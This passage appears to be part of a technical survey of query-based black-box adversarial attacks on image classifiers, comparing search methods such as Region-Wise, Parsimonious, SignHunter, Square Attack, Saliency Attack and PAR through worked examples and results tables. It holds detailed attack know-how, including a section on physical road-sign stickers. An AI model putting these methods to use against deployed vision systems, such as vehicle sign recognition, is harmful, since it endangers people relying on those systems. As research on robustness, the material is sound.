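| Picture | Window with 1/64 of the area | Window positions | Queries for six halvings, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 4 by 4 | 841 | 24 |
| 64 by 64 | 8 by 8 | 3,249 | 24 |
| 224 by 224 | 28 by 28 | 38,809 | 24 |

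The bottom-up search falls in between, because it has to scan the picture before it can grow anything. Suppose it scans a 32 by 32 picture with 2 by 2 squares that don't overlap, keeps the best five, and grows each one separately to 16 pixels. The scan takes 256 queries. Each square needs two doublings, with four directions to test each time, which adds 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 queries. The total is 296 per colour, 12 times as many as halving. If the squares overlap and the scan moves one pixel at a time, the total rises to 1,001. (These settings are only an illustration. Luo and Xu do not give the square size, the step between squares or the number of colours behind their main results.)

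Halving takes few queries partly because it can reach few regions. On a 32 by 32 picture, six halvings can end in a 4 by 4 square, but only in one of the 64 that form a regular grid over the picture. The sliding window tests all 841 possible 4 by 4 squares. However, halving can also end in rectangles of 2 by 8 or 1 by 16 pixels, in either orientation, which a square window cannot match. Altogether it can reach 320 rectangles, including the squares, and it uses 24 queries to look for a good one.

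A good location is worth a lot of queries. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took ready-made patches with fixed patterns and moved them across ImageNet pictures two pixels at a time. The table gives results for one of these patches, designed to look like a plate to a classifier, on ResNet-50:

| Patch size | Success at a random position | Success at the best position |
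|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 39% | 84% |
| 25 by 25 | 19% | 79% |

The smaller patch did much worse than the larger one at a random position but almost as well at its best position, so location seems to matter more as the region shrinks. The exact figures for the best position may be less reliable than they look, because they probably come from a small share of the pictures. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million queries, enough to test every position for only about 10,000 of the 1.5 million combinations of picture, patch and size in their full design.

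Testing every position of a 50 by 50 patch at this spacing takes 7,744 queries per picture. Five halvings would reach a smaller region, about 3% of the picture, in 20 queries. How useful this is depends on how often those 20 queries lead to a good region.

### How halving can lose the right region

Each round of halving keeps one candidate and discards the rest for good. The invented example below shows how this can go wrong. A picture has 16 blocks, four of which matter to the classifier:

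```
A . . .
. . E .
. . F .
. . . D
```

A and D are two interchangeable bicycle wheels, as in the earlier four-block example. The probability of "bicycle" starts at 0.10, gains 0.60 if A or D is visible, 0.12 if E is visible and 0.08 if F is visible. With nothing painted over, it is 0.90. Suppose the attack succeeds once the probability drops below 0.50, and the limit is two blocks, so the search has three rounds:

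| Round | Left | Right | Top | Bottom | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Right half |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Third column |
| 3 | n/a | n/a | 0.78 | 0.82 | Top of third column |

The search ends with E painted over and a probability of 0.78, so the attack fails. Painting over the two wheels, A and D, would have lowered the probability to 0.30. But no half of the picture contains both wheels, so the search drops A in the first round and D in the second, keeping the less important E and F each time.

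The search also makes a smaller mistake by missing E and F, a pair that a sliding window would have found. Painting over both gives 0.70, the best result for any two adjacent blocks, but the third round discards one of them because the midline of the picture runs between them.

The discontinuous version does better in the first round. One of its diagonal pairs covers A, F and D and lowers the probability to 0.22, so the search keeps both wheels. The search still has to halve that region twice more, and a later cut can separate the wheels.

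Another remedy is to keep several regions in each round. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) does this to explain classifiers' outputs on very large images, such as microscope slides, rather than to attack the classifiers. The search first masks each of 16 squares in turn. It then quarters every square whose masking changes the score by more than a set fraction of the largest change, and repeats the process on the smaller squares. If it quarters at most k squares at each of L levels, it needs at most 17 + 4kL queries.

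In the bicycle example, this search would keep both E and F if the fraction were set below two thirds, but it would still miss the wheels. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that their search can overlook redundant evidence and interactions between regions that lie apart.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Luo and Xu report these results for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Search | Success rate | Queries |
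|---|---|---|
| Top-down, continuous | 92.6% | 432 |
| Top-down, discontinuous | 97.4% | 864 |
| Exhaustive | 93.2% | 4,410 |

Continuous halving came within 0.6 percentage points of exhaustive search with about a tenth of the queries. Wrong choices like the one in the bicycle example seem to have done little harm on these pictures. This may be because a CIFAR-10 picture usually shows one object that fills much of the frame, so the best region is often near many other good ones. Photographs with several objects, or with small objects, would be a harder test.

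The discontinuous version failed on 2.6% of pictures, compared with 7.4% for the continuous one. Some of this improvement may have come from trying more colours rather than from using separate pieces. The continuous version's 432 queries equal 18 searches of 24 queries, and the discontinuous version's 864 equal 24 searches of 36. If each search used a different colour, the discontinuous version tried a third more colours.

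The discontinuous version also beat exhaustive search by 4.2 points, so the exhaustive search evidently covered only some of the possible regions or colours. Trying 18 colours at all 841 positions of a 4 by 4 window would take 15,138 queries, more than three times the 4,410 reported, so the search either used fewer colours or positions or stopped as soon as it succeeded. The 93.2% is a result for one baseline, not an upper limit on what solid regions can achieve.

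The baselines in Luo and Xu's comparisons differ in the colours and shapes they allow, and both can affect the result. Yang and colleagues found that letting their solid-rectangle attack choose its colour, instead of always using grey, cut the average area it needed by about a fifth, from 6.67% to 5.37% of the picture. An attack can therefore seem to search better only because it allows more colours.

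Yang and colleagues also tested the search more cleanly by comparing their reinforcement learning with an older random search, giving both methods three grey rectangles of any size and proportions. On ResNet-50, the two were about equally successful and used about 10,000 queries each, but the random search covered 18.1% of the image on average, compared with 6.6% for the learned search. Both methods used the same colour and shape, so the difference must come from how they searched, including the learned method's explicit penalty on area.

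No such test exists for the two directions of the Region-Wise Attack. Luo and Xu run top-down search only on the easier, untargeted task, which is where the 92.6% comes from, and bottom-up search only on the harder, targeted one. Any gap between their success rates could therefore come from the goal as well as the direction. The argument for matching each direction to its goal is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A direct test would run both searches on both goals with the same colours, area limit and number of queries. Later attacks that restrict the shape, such as Gupta and colleagues' strokes and Oe and colleagues' superpixels, change the shape and the search together, so they don't isolate the effect of direction either.

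### Road signs

Luo and Xu also tested the attack on road signs, adding two fine-tuning steps to make the painted regions more robust to changes in viewing conditions. They report that the attack works in the real world.

The white-box baseline for the Region-Wise Attack is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which also has a top-down step. It first computes a perturbation over the whole surface of the sign, with a penalty on the total size of the changes. The penalty pushes most changes towards zero, so those that remain are concentrated where the classifier is most vulnerable. The attacker looks at the result, places sticker-shaped masks over those places, and computes a new perturbation inside the masks. The sticker attack narrows the region once, rather than six times as in the Region-Wise Attack, but it requires the classifier's gradients, while the Region-Wise Attack needs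 only its scores. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their attack could work without gradients.

Physical tests can be sensitive to details unrelated to the region. Eykholt and colleagues normally cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign lined up with the pictures used to design the stickers. When they used partly random crops instead, the stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Misalignment thus harmed the targeted goal more than the untargeted one, as one would expect if hiding evidence needs less precision than creating it.

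An attack that needs scores is also hard to use on the road, because an attacker can't normally read a car's label probabilities. Zimmer and colleagues assume access through something like a debug interface. Without it, the attacker has to find the region on a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues tested commercial vehicles this way, and their attacks largely failed. Poor replication probably doesn't explain the failures, since their version of Eykholt and colleagues' method succeeded 60.5% of the time on research models, close to the 63.5% in the original paper. They did not test the Region-Wise Attack.

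## Dividing the image into finer and finer blocks

Each round, the Region-Wise Attack splits one region in half and discards one of the halves. Several other score-based attacks divide the picture without discarding anything. They first find a rough pattern of changes in large blocks, then split the blocks and correct the pattern in smaller pieces. Most of these attacks change the whole picture and search only for whether to make each block brighter or darker. The Saliency Attack can also leave a block unchanged, so it also has to choose which areas to alter.

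### Moving every value up or down

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reduces the search to choosing whether to move each colour value in the image up or down by the full limit ε. For a small change d, the loss rises by roughly the sum of g(i) × d(i), the gradient term in the earlier formula for the loss. Each product is largest when d(i) goes as far as the limit allows in the direction of the gradient's sign. Moon and colleagues checked this against projected gradient descent, which can produce any change between −ε and +ε. On CIFAR-10, most of its changes ended at −ε or +ε.

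Let S be the set of values that move up while all the others move down, and let F(S) be the resulting loss. A picture with n values has 2^n such sets, far too many to try, so the attack builds S step by step. At each step it looks at the marginal gain, which is how much the loss rises when one more element joins the set:

`gain(e | S) = F(S with e added) − F(S)`

Here e is a whole block of values that move together. The search goes as follows:

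1. Start with S empty, so that every value in the picture is ε darker, and divide the picture into large square blocks.
2. Add the block with the largest gain to S, and repeat for as long as the largest gain is positive.
3. Remove blocks from S for as long as a removal raises the loss.
4. Split every block into four, let each quarter keep its current direction, and repeat from step 2.

The attack stops when the label changes or the queries run out. Each block belongs to a single colour channel, so the same square can become redder and less blue. For ImageNet, Moon and colleagues compute the perturbation on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels and stretch it to fit the classifier's input. The number of blocks quadruples at each level:

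| Block size in pixels | Blocks per colour channel | Blocks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 64 | 192 |
| 16 by 16 | 256 | 768 |
| 8 by 8 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| 4 by 4 | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| 2 by 2 | 16,384 | 49,152 |
| 1 by 1 | 65,536 | 196,608 |

The attack makes at least one query per block at each level, so the first three levels take at least 4,032 queries, and the fourth, with 4 by 4 blocks, would take another 12,288. With the usual limit of 10,000, the attack cannot finish even the fourth level. Moon and colleagues report that it rarely needs to, because most attacks succeed while the blocks are still large.

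Measuring gains uses the most queries. A plain greedy search measures every remaining block before each addition, so adding 50 of the 192 blocks would take 8,375 queries. The Parsimonious attack avoids most of these measurements with a heap, a data structure that keeps the entry with the largest value on top. Suppose the attack has just added one block, and the recorded gains for the next three are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The attack remeasures only the 0.7 block. If its gain has dropped to 0.5, which is still above 0.4, the attack adds the block without checking the other two. If its gain has dropped to 0.3, the block goes back into the heap and the attack measures the next one.

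Moon and colleagues also process the blocks in batches of 64, so the attack can start improving the picture after measuring 64 blocks instead of all 192.

### Gains that grow

The heap saves queries safely only if gains never grow. An old gain is then an upper limit on the current one, and a block with a low old gain cannot have become the best choice. Functions with this property are called submodular. Formally, F is submodular if

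`gain(e | A) ≥ gain(e | B)  whenever B contains all of A and e is not in B`

In other words, an element's contribution never grows as the set gains other elements. The bicycle examples in earlier sections break this rule because blacking out the second wheel has no effect until the first wheel is black.

Moon and colleagues give a smaller counterexample, with only two pixels. Both start at 0, the limit ε is 1, and the loss is

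`loss = log(1 + e^(x1 + x2))`

Each pixel can move to −1 or +1, which gives four possible pictures:

| Pixels in S | x1 | x2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0.127 |
| First only | +1 | −1 | 0.693 |
| Second only | −1 | +1 | 0.693 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | 2.127 |

Raising the second pixel increases F by 0.693 − 0.127 = 0.57 on its own, and by 2.127 − 0.693 = 1.43 after the first pixel has been raised. Because the increase is larger in the second case, F is not submodular.

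This classifier adds the two pixels, so they do not interact inside it. The gain grows because the loss is nearly flat while the classifier is confident in the right label and gets steeper as it loses confidence. If the attack used the sum x1 + x2 as its loss, changing each pixel would give a gain of exactly 2 in either order. Some violations of submodularity therefore come from the choice of loss. The bicycle wheels are a harder case because there the classifier itself combines the two regions.

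Greedy search still reaches the highest loss in the two-pixel example by raising one pixel and then the other. With more pixels, though, the heap can cause a mistake. Suppose the first pixel is already in S and a third pixel has a gain of 0.75. The heap still lists the second pixel's gain as 0.57, so the attack adds the third pixel, although the second would now gain 1.43. This often does little harm, because the second pixel will probably reach the top of the heap later. Like the single-block searches in earlier sections, the attack can also miss a pair of blocks that help only together.

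If a search maximizes a non-negative submodular function by adding and removing elements until neither helps, either the set it finds or the set of all remaining elements reaches at least a third of the best possible value. Moon and colleagues prove a weaker version for approximately submodular functions. Their bound subtracts a penalty equal to the worst violation of submodularity times a factor that can grow with the square of the number of blocks, so with hundreds of blocks, even small violations could make the bound worthless. Their ImageNet attack also does only one round of additions and removals at each block size, while the proof assumes that the search continues until neither helps.

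Experiments support greedy search better than theory does. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding elements greedily reached about the same loss as projected gradient descent, which uses the gradients, and alternating additions and removals did slightly better. Violations of submodularity evidently did not ruin the search on these images.

### How well the Parsimonious attack works

Moon and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. They compared it with Bandits, then the leading black-box attack, which estimates gradients from random probes and carries information from one estimate to the next. These are the results for untargeted attacks with at most 10,000 queries per picture, where the largest allowed change is a fraction of the full brightness scale:

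| Largest change to a value | Parsimonious: success | Parsimonious: average queries | Bandits: success | Bandits: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 94.9% | 1,030 |
| 0.03 | 95.9% | 1,129 | 91.3% | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 72.4% | 2,318 |

The averages include only successful attacks. This puts the better attack at a disadvantage, because it also succeeds on hard pictures that take many queries. For a fairer comparison, Moon and colleagues used only pictures on which a weaker attack, NES, had also succeeded. At a limit of 0.05, the Parsimonious attack needed an average of 376 queries on these pictures, and Bandits needed 603.

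Targeted attacks took about ten times as many queries. With up to 100,000 allowed, the Parsimonious attack produced the chosen label on 99.9% of 1,000 pictures and averaged 7,485 queries. Bandits succeeded on 92.3% and averaged 26,421. Part of this gap may reflect how well the researchers tuned Bandits, whose developers had not reported results for targeted attacks. The Parsimonious attack has little to tune besides the initial block size, and its success rate stayed high with initial blocks of 32, 64 and 128 pixels.

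The 98.5% shows that a coarse pattern of brighter and darker blocks is usually enough to fool this classifier. As with other whole-picture attacks, the results don't show whether any one block would have worked alone, or how small an area an attacker could alter and still succeed.

*GreedyPixel* points out that a search confined to blocks cannot guarantee the best perturbation, even with unlimited queries, because it cannot produce most pixel-level patterns. The Parsimonious attack would eventually divide its blocks down to single values, but not within 10,000 queries.

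### SignHunter and Square Attack

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, make the same choice between up and down without ranking blocks. Their attack, SignHunter, reverses the direction of every value at once and keeps the reversal unless the loss falls. It then does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on. Each reversal takes one query.

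Suppose there are four values with equally strong gradients, all of which should go up:

```
+ + - -    starting pattern
- - + +    reverse everything: same loss, keep
+ + + +    reverse the first half: higher loss, keep
```

SignHunter takes three queries here, counting the starting pattern, while reversing one value at a time would take five. If a picture with 150,528 values had the same arrangement, SignHunter would still take three queries, and reversing one value at a time would take 150,529.

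SignHunter assumes that the values contribute separately to the loss, as they do for very small changes. Under that assumption, it does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, which takes the direction for each value from the gradient. It needs about two queries per value to do so, or over 500,000 for Inception v3. In practice, an attacker needs only some of the directions to be correct. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave the fast gradient sign method the correct direction for the 30% of values with the largest gradients and random directions for the rest, it still fooled the classifiers about 70% of the time.

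Equal division works badly when a part contains some values that should go up and others that should go down, because their effects cancel and reversing the whole part barely changes the loss. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this is likely to happen by taking the 2% of values with the largest gradients and measuring how far each direction continues before it reverses. The average was about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Isolating a single value among 150,528 takes about 17 halvings.

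Liu and colleagues studied decision-based attacks that divide the image in the same way as SignHunter. Their alternative starts from a patterned perturbation and reverses each stretch of values changed in the same direction as a unit. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, this succeeded on 85.5% of pictures, compared with 75.5% for equal division from the same starting pattern. When they started from a uniform perturbation, which has no pattern to follow, both methods succeeded on 75.5%. The grouping of values therefore seems to explain the improvement.

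Square Attack has no fixed grid. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and a random direction for each colour channel, and keeps the change only if it lowers the margin. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries on a 224 by 224 picture, they are 50 pixels wide at first, 25 after 50 queries, 13 after 1,000 and 3 by the end. A square can land anywhere, so a good region can't be split by an arbitrary line like the one between blocks E and F in the bicycle picture. Keeping the changed pixels together also reduces the number of queries needed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of pixels at random, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339.

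They compared the attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

The Parsimonious row comes from Moon and colleagues' own paper, which used different pictures. It is still striking that random squares did better than a search that measures and ranks its blocks. This is probably partly because the limit is generous. When many patterns work, an attack that tries one immediately has an advantage over one that uses its first queries to measure blocks.

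The ranking of the attacks changes under tighter limits. Oe and colleagues ran the three attacks on 19 ImageNet classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks, with changes of at most 4/255 (about 0.016). After 100 iterations, SignHunter had the highest success rate on all 19. After 1,000, the Parsimonious attack did best on most of them. On the ordinary ResNet-50, however, Square Attack reached 84.6%, SignHunter 80.8% and the Parsimonious attack 72.0%.

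SignHunter may lose its early lead because of the shape of its blocks, which are horizontal strips. By the thousandth query, each strip holds about 300 values, or roughly one row of pixels in one colour channel. At that point, the Parsimonious attack still uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 29 query-based attacks under the same conditions in *BlackboxBench*. Among score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best of those that use random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients. Attacks that also use a surrogate model did better than either.

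### Leaving some blocks unchanged

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, give each value a third option. It can go up by ε, go down by ε, or stay as it was. The attack therefore has to choose an area as well as a pattern. It first rules out everything that a salient-object detector places in the background, and then searches the rest:

1. Divide the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and ignore any part of a block that lies in the background.
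2. Try moving each block up and then down, record the better result, and rank the blocks by it.
3. Take the top block, and keep the change if it improves on the best loss so far.
4. Split that block into four and try reversing each quarter. If the best reversal helps, keep it and split that quarter in the same way, down to single pixels if necessary.
5. When no smaller piece helps, go back up a level and try the next-best block there.

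If this search ends without success and queries remain, the attack starts another round with initial blocks half as wide. Going back up a level, known as backtracking, lets the attack return to blocks it ranked low, so an early mistake does less harm than in the Region-Wise Attack.

After a block is split, Step 4 reverses the direction of the change in a quarter but never restores its original pixels. The altered area can therefore only grow, as in a bottom-up search, while the pattern inside it gets finer from the top down. The area stays small because the attack adds a few blocks at a time and stops once the label changes.

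Dai and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception v3, with changes of up to 0.05. They also ran the Parsimonious attack and Square Attack inside the same salient regions. With at most 10,000 queries per picture, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Values changed | Success with low visible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 100% | 14.8% |
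| Parsimonious, salient region only | 96.0% | 35.5% | 12.6% |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 99.0% | 2.4% |
| Square Attack, salient region only | 96.0% | 34.3% | 22.8% |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 3.4% | 85.8% |

The Saliency Attack had a success rate 6.1 percentage points lower than the Parsimonious attack but changed about a thirtieth as many values. The detector accounts for the smaller part of that reduction. Confining the Parsimonious attack to the salient region cut the number of changed values by a factor of 2.8, and the Saliency Attack's search within that region cut it by a further factor of ten.

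The last column counts successes that score 30 or less on "most apparent distortion", an estimate of how visible a change is to people. Dai and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at example pictures, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement. The Saliency Attack would probably still be ahead with a somewhat different threshold, because the gap between 85.8% and 22.8% is so large.

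Allowing more queries recovers some of the lost success. With 3,000 queries, the Saliency Attack succeeded on 84.3% of pictures, 8.1 points behind the Parsimonious attack, which searches the whole picture. With 30,000, it succeeded on 94.8% and the gap narrowed to 5.0 points, while the share of values it changed rose only from 2.9% to 4.0%.

### What the detector and the search contribute

Dai and colleagues then varied the region and the search separately, on 1,000 pictures:

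| Version | Success rate | Average queries | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% |
| Everything except the salient region | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% |
| Whole picture | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% |
| Salient region, greedy search | 56.0% | 2,727 | 4.7% |

Without the detector, the attack succeeded slightly more often and changed almost as few values, but it used 31% more queries. The search often reached the salient region anyway, and Dai and colleagues note that the perturbations were frequently the same or nearly the same with and without the detector. The detector mainly saves queries that the attack would otherwise use to test the background.

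Attacks on the background succeeded less often than attacks on the salient region and had to change more values, even though the background is larger. The Parsimonious attack changes every value it is allowed to, so its 35.5% is also roughly the salient region's average share of the image, which leaves the background nearly twice as large. Attacks on the background still succeeded on 78.2% of pictures, so an attacker could fool this classifier on most pictures without changing the main object.

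The last row makes greedy search look very poor, but the comparison changes two things at once. The greedy version always uses blocks of the same size. The full attack uses a different order of search and can also move to smaller blocks. Dai and colleagues tried the greedy version with four sizes and used the best of them, 32 pixels, in the comparison above:

| Block width in pixels | Success rate | Average queries | Values changed |
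|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20.6% | 57 | 12.8% |
| 64 | 37.4% | 512 | 10.2% |
| 32 | 56.0% | 2,727 | 4.7% |
| 16 | 35.4% | 4,039 | 0.8% |

Large blocks are quick to test, but there are few of them, and each must be altered as a whole. With blocks of 16 pixels, the successful attacks changed very little of the picture, but nearly two thirds of attacks failed, probably because measuring all the blocks again after every addition used up the queries. No single block size both kept the changes small and succeeded often, which supports starting with larger blocks and refining only the promising ones. A fairer test of the search order would give the greedy version the same sequence of block sizes and a heap like the Parsimonious attack's to save queries.

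The size of the first blocks matters in the full Saliency Attack too. Dai and colleagues tried widths from 128 pixels down to 8. In one example, starting at 128 produced a perturbation that covered a dog's whole face, while starting at 32 or 16 confined it mostly to an ear. Each reduction in width made the changes less visible. The success rate rose as the width shrank to 16, then fell at 8. Halving the width from 16 to 8 quadruples the number of blocks the attack must rank before it can refine any of them, which left too few of the 10,000 queries for refinement.

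## Altering the whole image first, then restoring regions

The attacks in the previous section use scores to decide which blocks to change. An attacker who sees only labels cannot choose blocks this way, because most changes to a correctly classified image do not change its label.

Queries become more informative if the attacker starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, because either result helps the attacker decide which pixels to restore. The attacker copies some of the original pixels back into the image and queries the classifier again. If the label is still wrong, those pixels didn't need to change, and the attacker keeps the originals. If the label is right again, the attacker undoes the restoration.

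For an untargeted attack, the starting picture is usually the original plus enough noise to change the label. For a targeted attack, it is usually a photograph that the classifier already gives the target label. If s is the starting picture, the altered picture is

`x' = x + m * (s − x)`

The altered picture takes its pixels from s where the mask m is 1 and from the original where m is 0. The mask starts with ones everywhere that s and the original differ, and the search turns ones into zeros to restore original pixels. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, point out that the search then doesn't have to choose colours, only whether to alter each pixel. In one of their examples, altering 78 of a picture's 50,176 pixels was enough to change the classification from "traffic light" to "street sign".

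Fixing the colours also limits what the attack can find, because the best colour for a pixel may not be the one in the starting picture. The white-box L0 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids this limit by using gradients to adjust the remaining changes each time it shrinks the set of pixels it may change.

### Pointwise and SparseEvo

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced Pointwise, probably the first label-only attack that tries to alter as few pixels as possible. It adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier mislabels the image. It then goes through the altered pixels and restores each one if the label stays wrong. It repeats this until restoring any one of the remaining altered pixels would correct the label.

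Pointwise was developed for pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph has 64 times as many, so one pass over a fully altered photograph takes 50,176 queries. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran Pointwise in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 and found that a median of 66% of the colour values were still altered after 20,000 queries.

The order in which Pointwise tests pixels can also make it leave more of them altered than necessary. Suppose the label stays wrong as long as pixel A is altered or pixels B and C both are. If the attack tests A first, it restores A and must then leave both B and C altered. If it tests B first, it ends with only A altered. After restoring A, it can't reach this smaller change, because it never alters a restored pixel again.

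Vo and colleagues' attack, SparseEvo, restores many pixels per query and uses earlier successes to choose them. It keeps a collection of masks that all give a wrong label. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take the mask with the least distortion and two others at random.
2. Mix the two others by taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability.
3. Starting from the best mask, restore every pixel that is 0 in the mix, plus a small random share of the rest.
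4. Query the result. If the label is still wrong, replace the worst mask in the collection with the new one.

Here is an example with six pixels, before the random restorations:

```
best mask             1 1 1 1 0 1
mix of two others     1 0 1 0 1 1
new mask              1 0 1 0 0 1
```

The new mask restores the second and fourth pixels because other masks succeeded without altering them. This guess can fail, since one mask may have succeeded without altering the second pixel and the other without altering the fourth, while the classifier gives the wrong label only if at least one of them is altered. SparseEvo also can't alter a pixel again once its best mask has restored it, so it can get trapped like Pointwise, although it starts with several different masks.

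Both attacks can leave altered pixels scattered across the picture. DevoPatch, from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), keeps them in one patch. It also starts from a picture with the target label and uses an evolutionary search. But it describes the patch by a pair of points instead of a mask over every pixel, and it favors smaller patches.

### Moving furthest where the pictures differ most

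An attack can also restore the original image gradually. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified picture and takes small steps towards the original. At each step it also moves randomly sideways, to look for a route along which the label stays wrong. The standard version makes these random moves about equally large everywhere, even where the two pictures already match. It later has to undo the changes it made there.

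*Guessing Smart* reduces this waste by multiplying the random move by a mask equal to the remaining difference:

`M(i) = |x'(i) − x(i)|`

Suppose three values differ from the original by 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the random move is equally large at all three. The mask makes the move six times as large at the first value as at the second and cancels it at the third. The attack then rescales the whole move to the length it had before masking and recomputes the mask at the next step.

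The paper tests the mask in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 15,000 queries each. An attack succeeds if its total distortion is less than that of changing every value by 0.05.

| Random moves | Success without the mask | Success with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at every value | 33% | 44% |
| Smooth noise patterns | 57% | 80% |

With smooth noise, the mask also cut the median number of queries from 10,826 to 5,485. The choice of starting picture probably helped, because each attack started from the available photograph of the target label that was closest to the original, and the mask works best when the two pictures have similar backgrounds. The mask makes values that are close to the original move less, but most of them never return to it exactly, so the mask doesn't limit the altered area.

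### Patch-wise Adversarial Removal

Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) restores whole blocks exactly. In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) observe that noise matters much more in some blocks than in others. They define a block's noise sensitivity as the smallest share of its noise that has to stay for the label to remain wrong. The attacker can restore the whole block if its sensitivity is 0, while any reduction in its noise brings back the right label if its sensitivity is 1. On a small vision transformer, many blocks of 16 by 16 pixels had a sensitivity of 0.

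Measuring sensitivity this precisely takes several queries per block, so PAR keeps a rougher record in two masks with one entry per block. The noise mask N holds the distortion in each block:

`N(b) = square root of the sum of (x'(i) − x(i))² over all values i in block b`

The sensitivity mask S holds 1 for every block at first, and 0 after an attempt to restore that block has failed. PAR multiplies the two masks and always tests the block with the largest product. It thus goes for the restorations that would remove the most noise and skips those that have already failed. For photographs, the steps are:

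1. Add random noise until the label is wrong, and divide the picture into blocks 56 pixels wide.
2. Restore the block with the largest N × S and query the picture.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the restoration and set the block's N to 0. Otherwise, undo it and set the block's S to 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every product is 0. Then halve the width of the blocks, recompute N, and reset S to 1.
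5. Stop after testing the blocks that are 7 pixels wide, or earlier if the queries run out.

The Saliency Attack does the reverse, starting from the original image and adding changes in ever smaller blocks.

Take a picture with only four blocks and these starting masks:

```
noise     sensitivity     product
5 3       1 1             5 3
4 1       1 1             4 1
```

The total distortion is the square root of 25 + 9 + 16 + 1, or 7.14. Suppose the label depends on the noise in the bottom half:

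| Query | Block restored | Label | Action | Products afterwards | Total distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | Wrong | Keep | 0, 3, 4, 1 | 5.10 |
| 2 | Bottom left | Right | Undo | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 5.10 |
| 3 | Top right | Wrong | Keep | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.12 |
| 4 | Bottom right | Right | Undo | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.12 |

PAR now splits each block into four. The top half contains no noise, so only eight of the 16 smaller blocks need testing. If the noise is spread evenly within each block, the smaller blocks at the bottom left have a distortion of 2 each and those at the bottom right 0.5 each, so PAR tests the bottom left first. If it restores two blocks there and three at the bottom right, the total distortion drops to 2.87 after 12 queries altogether.

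On a 224 by 224 picture, the four block sizes give 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,360 possible tests. PAR needed far fewer, because it usually cleared large areas early. It averaged 203 queries on VGG-19, a convolutional network, and 247 on a small vision transformer. Shi and colleagues also varied the first and last block sizes on VGG-19, and let the Boundary Attack use whatever remained of 1,000 queries:

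| First width | Last width | Queries used by PAR | Final median distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 56 | 17 | 6.21 |
| 56 | 7 | 203 | 4.34 |
| 14 | 7 | 415 | 4.79 |
| 56 | 1 | 812 | 4.95 |
| 7 | 1 | 945 | 13.05 |

Starting with small blocks wastes queries on areas that PAR could have cleared in a few large pieces. Continuing down to single pixels also wastes queries, because even a successful test removes very little noise.

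The noise mask probably contributes less than the change in block size. The starting noise has the same strength everywhere, so blocks of equal size contain nearly equal amounts of it. For blocks 56 pixels wide, random variation makes a difference of less than 1%, and clipping at black and white adds some more. The first blocks tested are therefore close to a random choice. In a targeted attack, the starting photograph may differ from the original much more in some blocks than in others, so the noise mask could be more useful. Shi and colleagues did not compare their order with a random one.

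### PAR on convolutional networks and transformers

Shi and colleagues tested PAR on eight convolutional networks and ten vision transformers or hybrids, both alone and as a starting point for seven other label-only attacks. On ImageNet, PAR alone reduced the median distortion from 58.60 to 9.19 on ResNet-101 and from 96.25 to 15.10 on a small vision transformer. These are the median distortions for four of the other attacks, with and without PAR:

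| Attack | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR | Transformer, alone | Transformer, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 35.13 | 8.92 | 65.81 | 14.55 |
| Boundary Attack | 16.25 | 7.29 | 21.52 | 11.09 |
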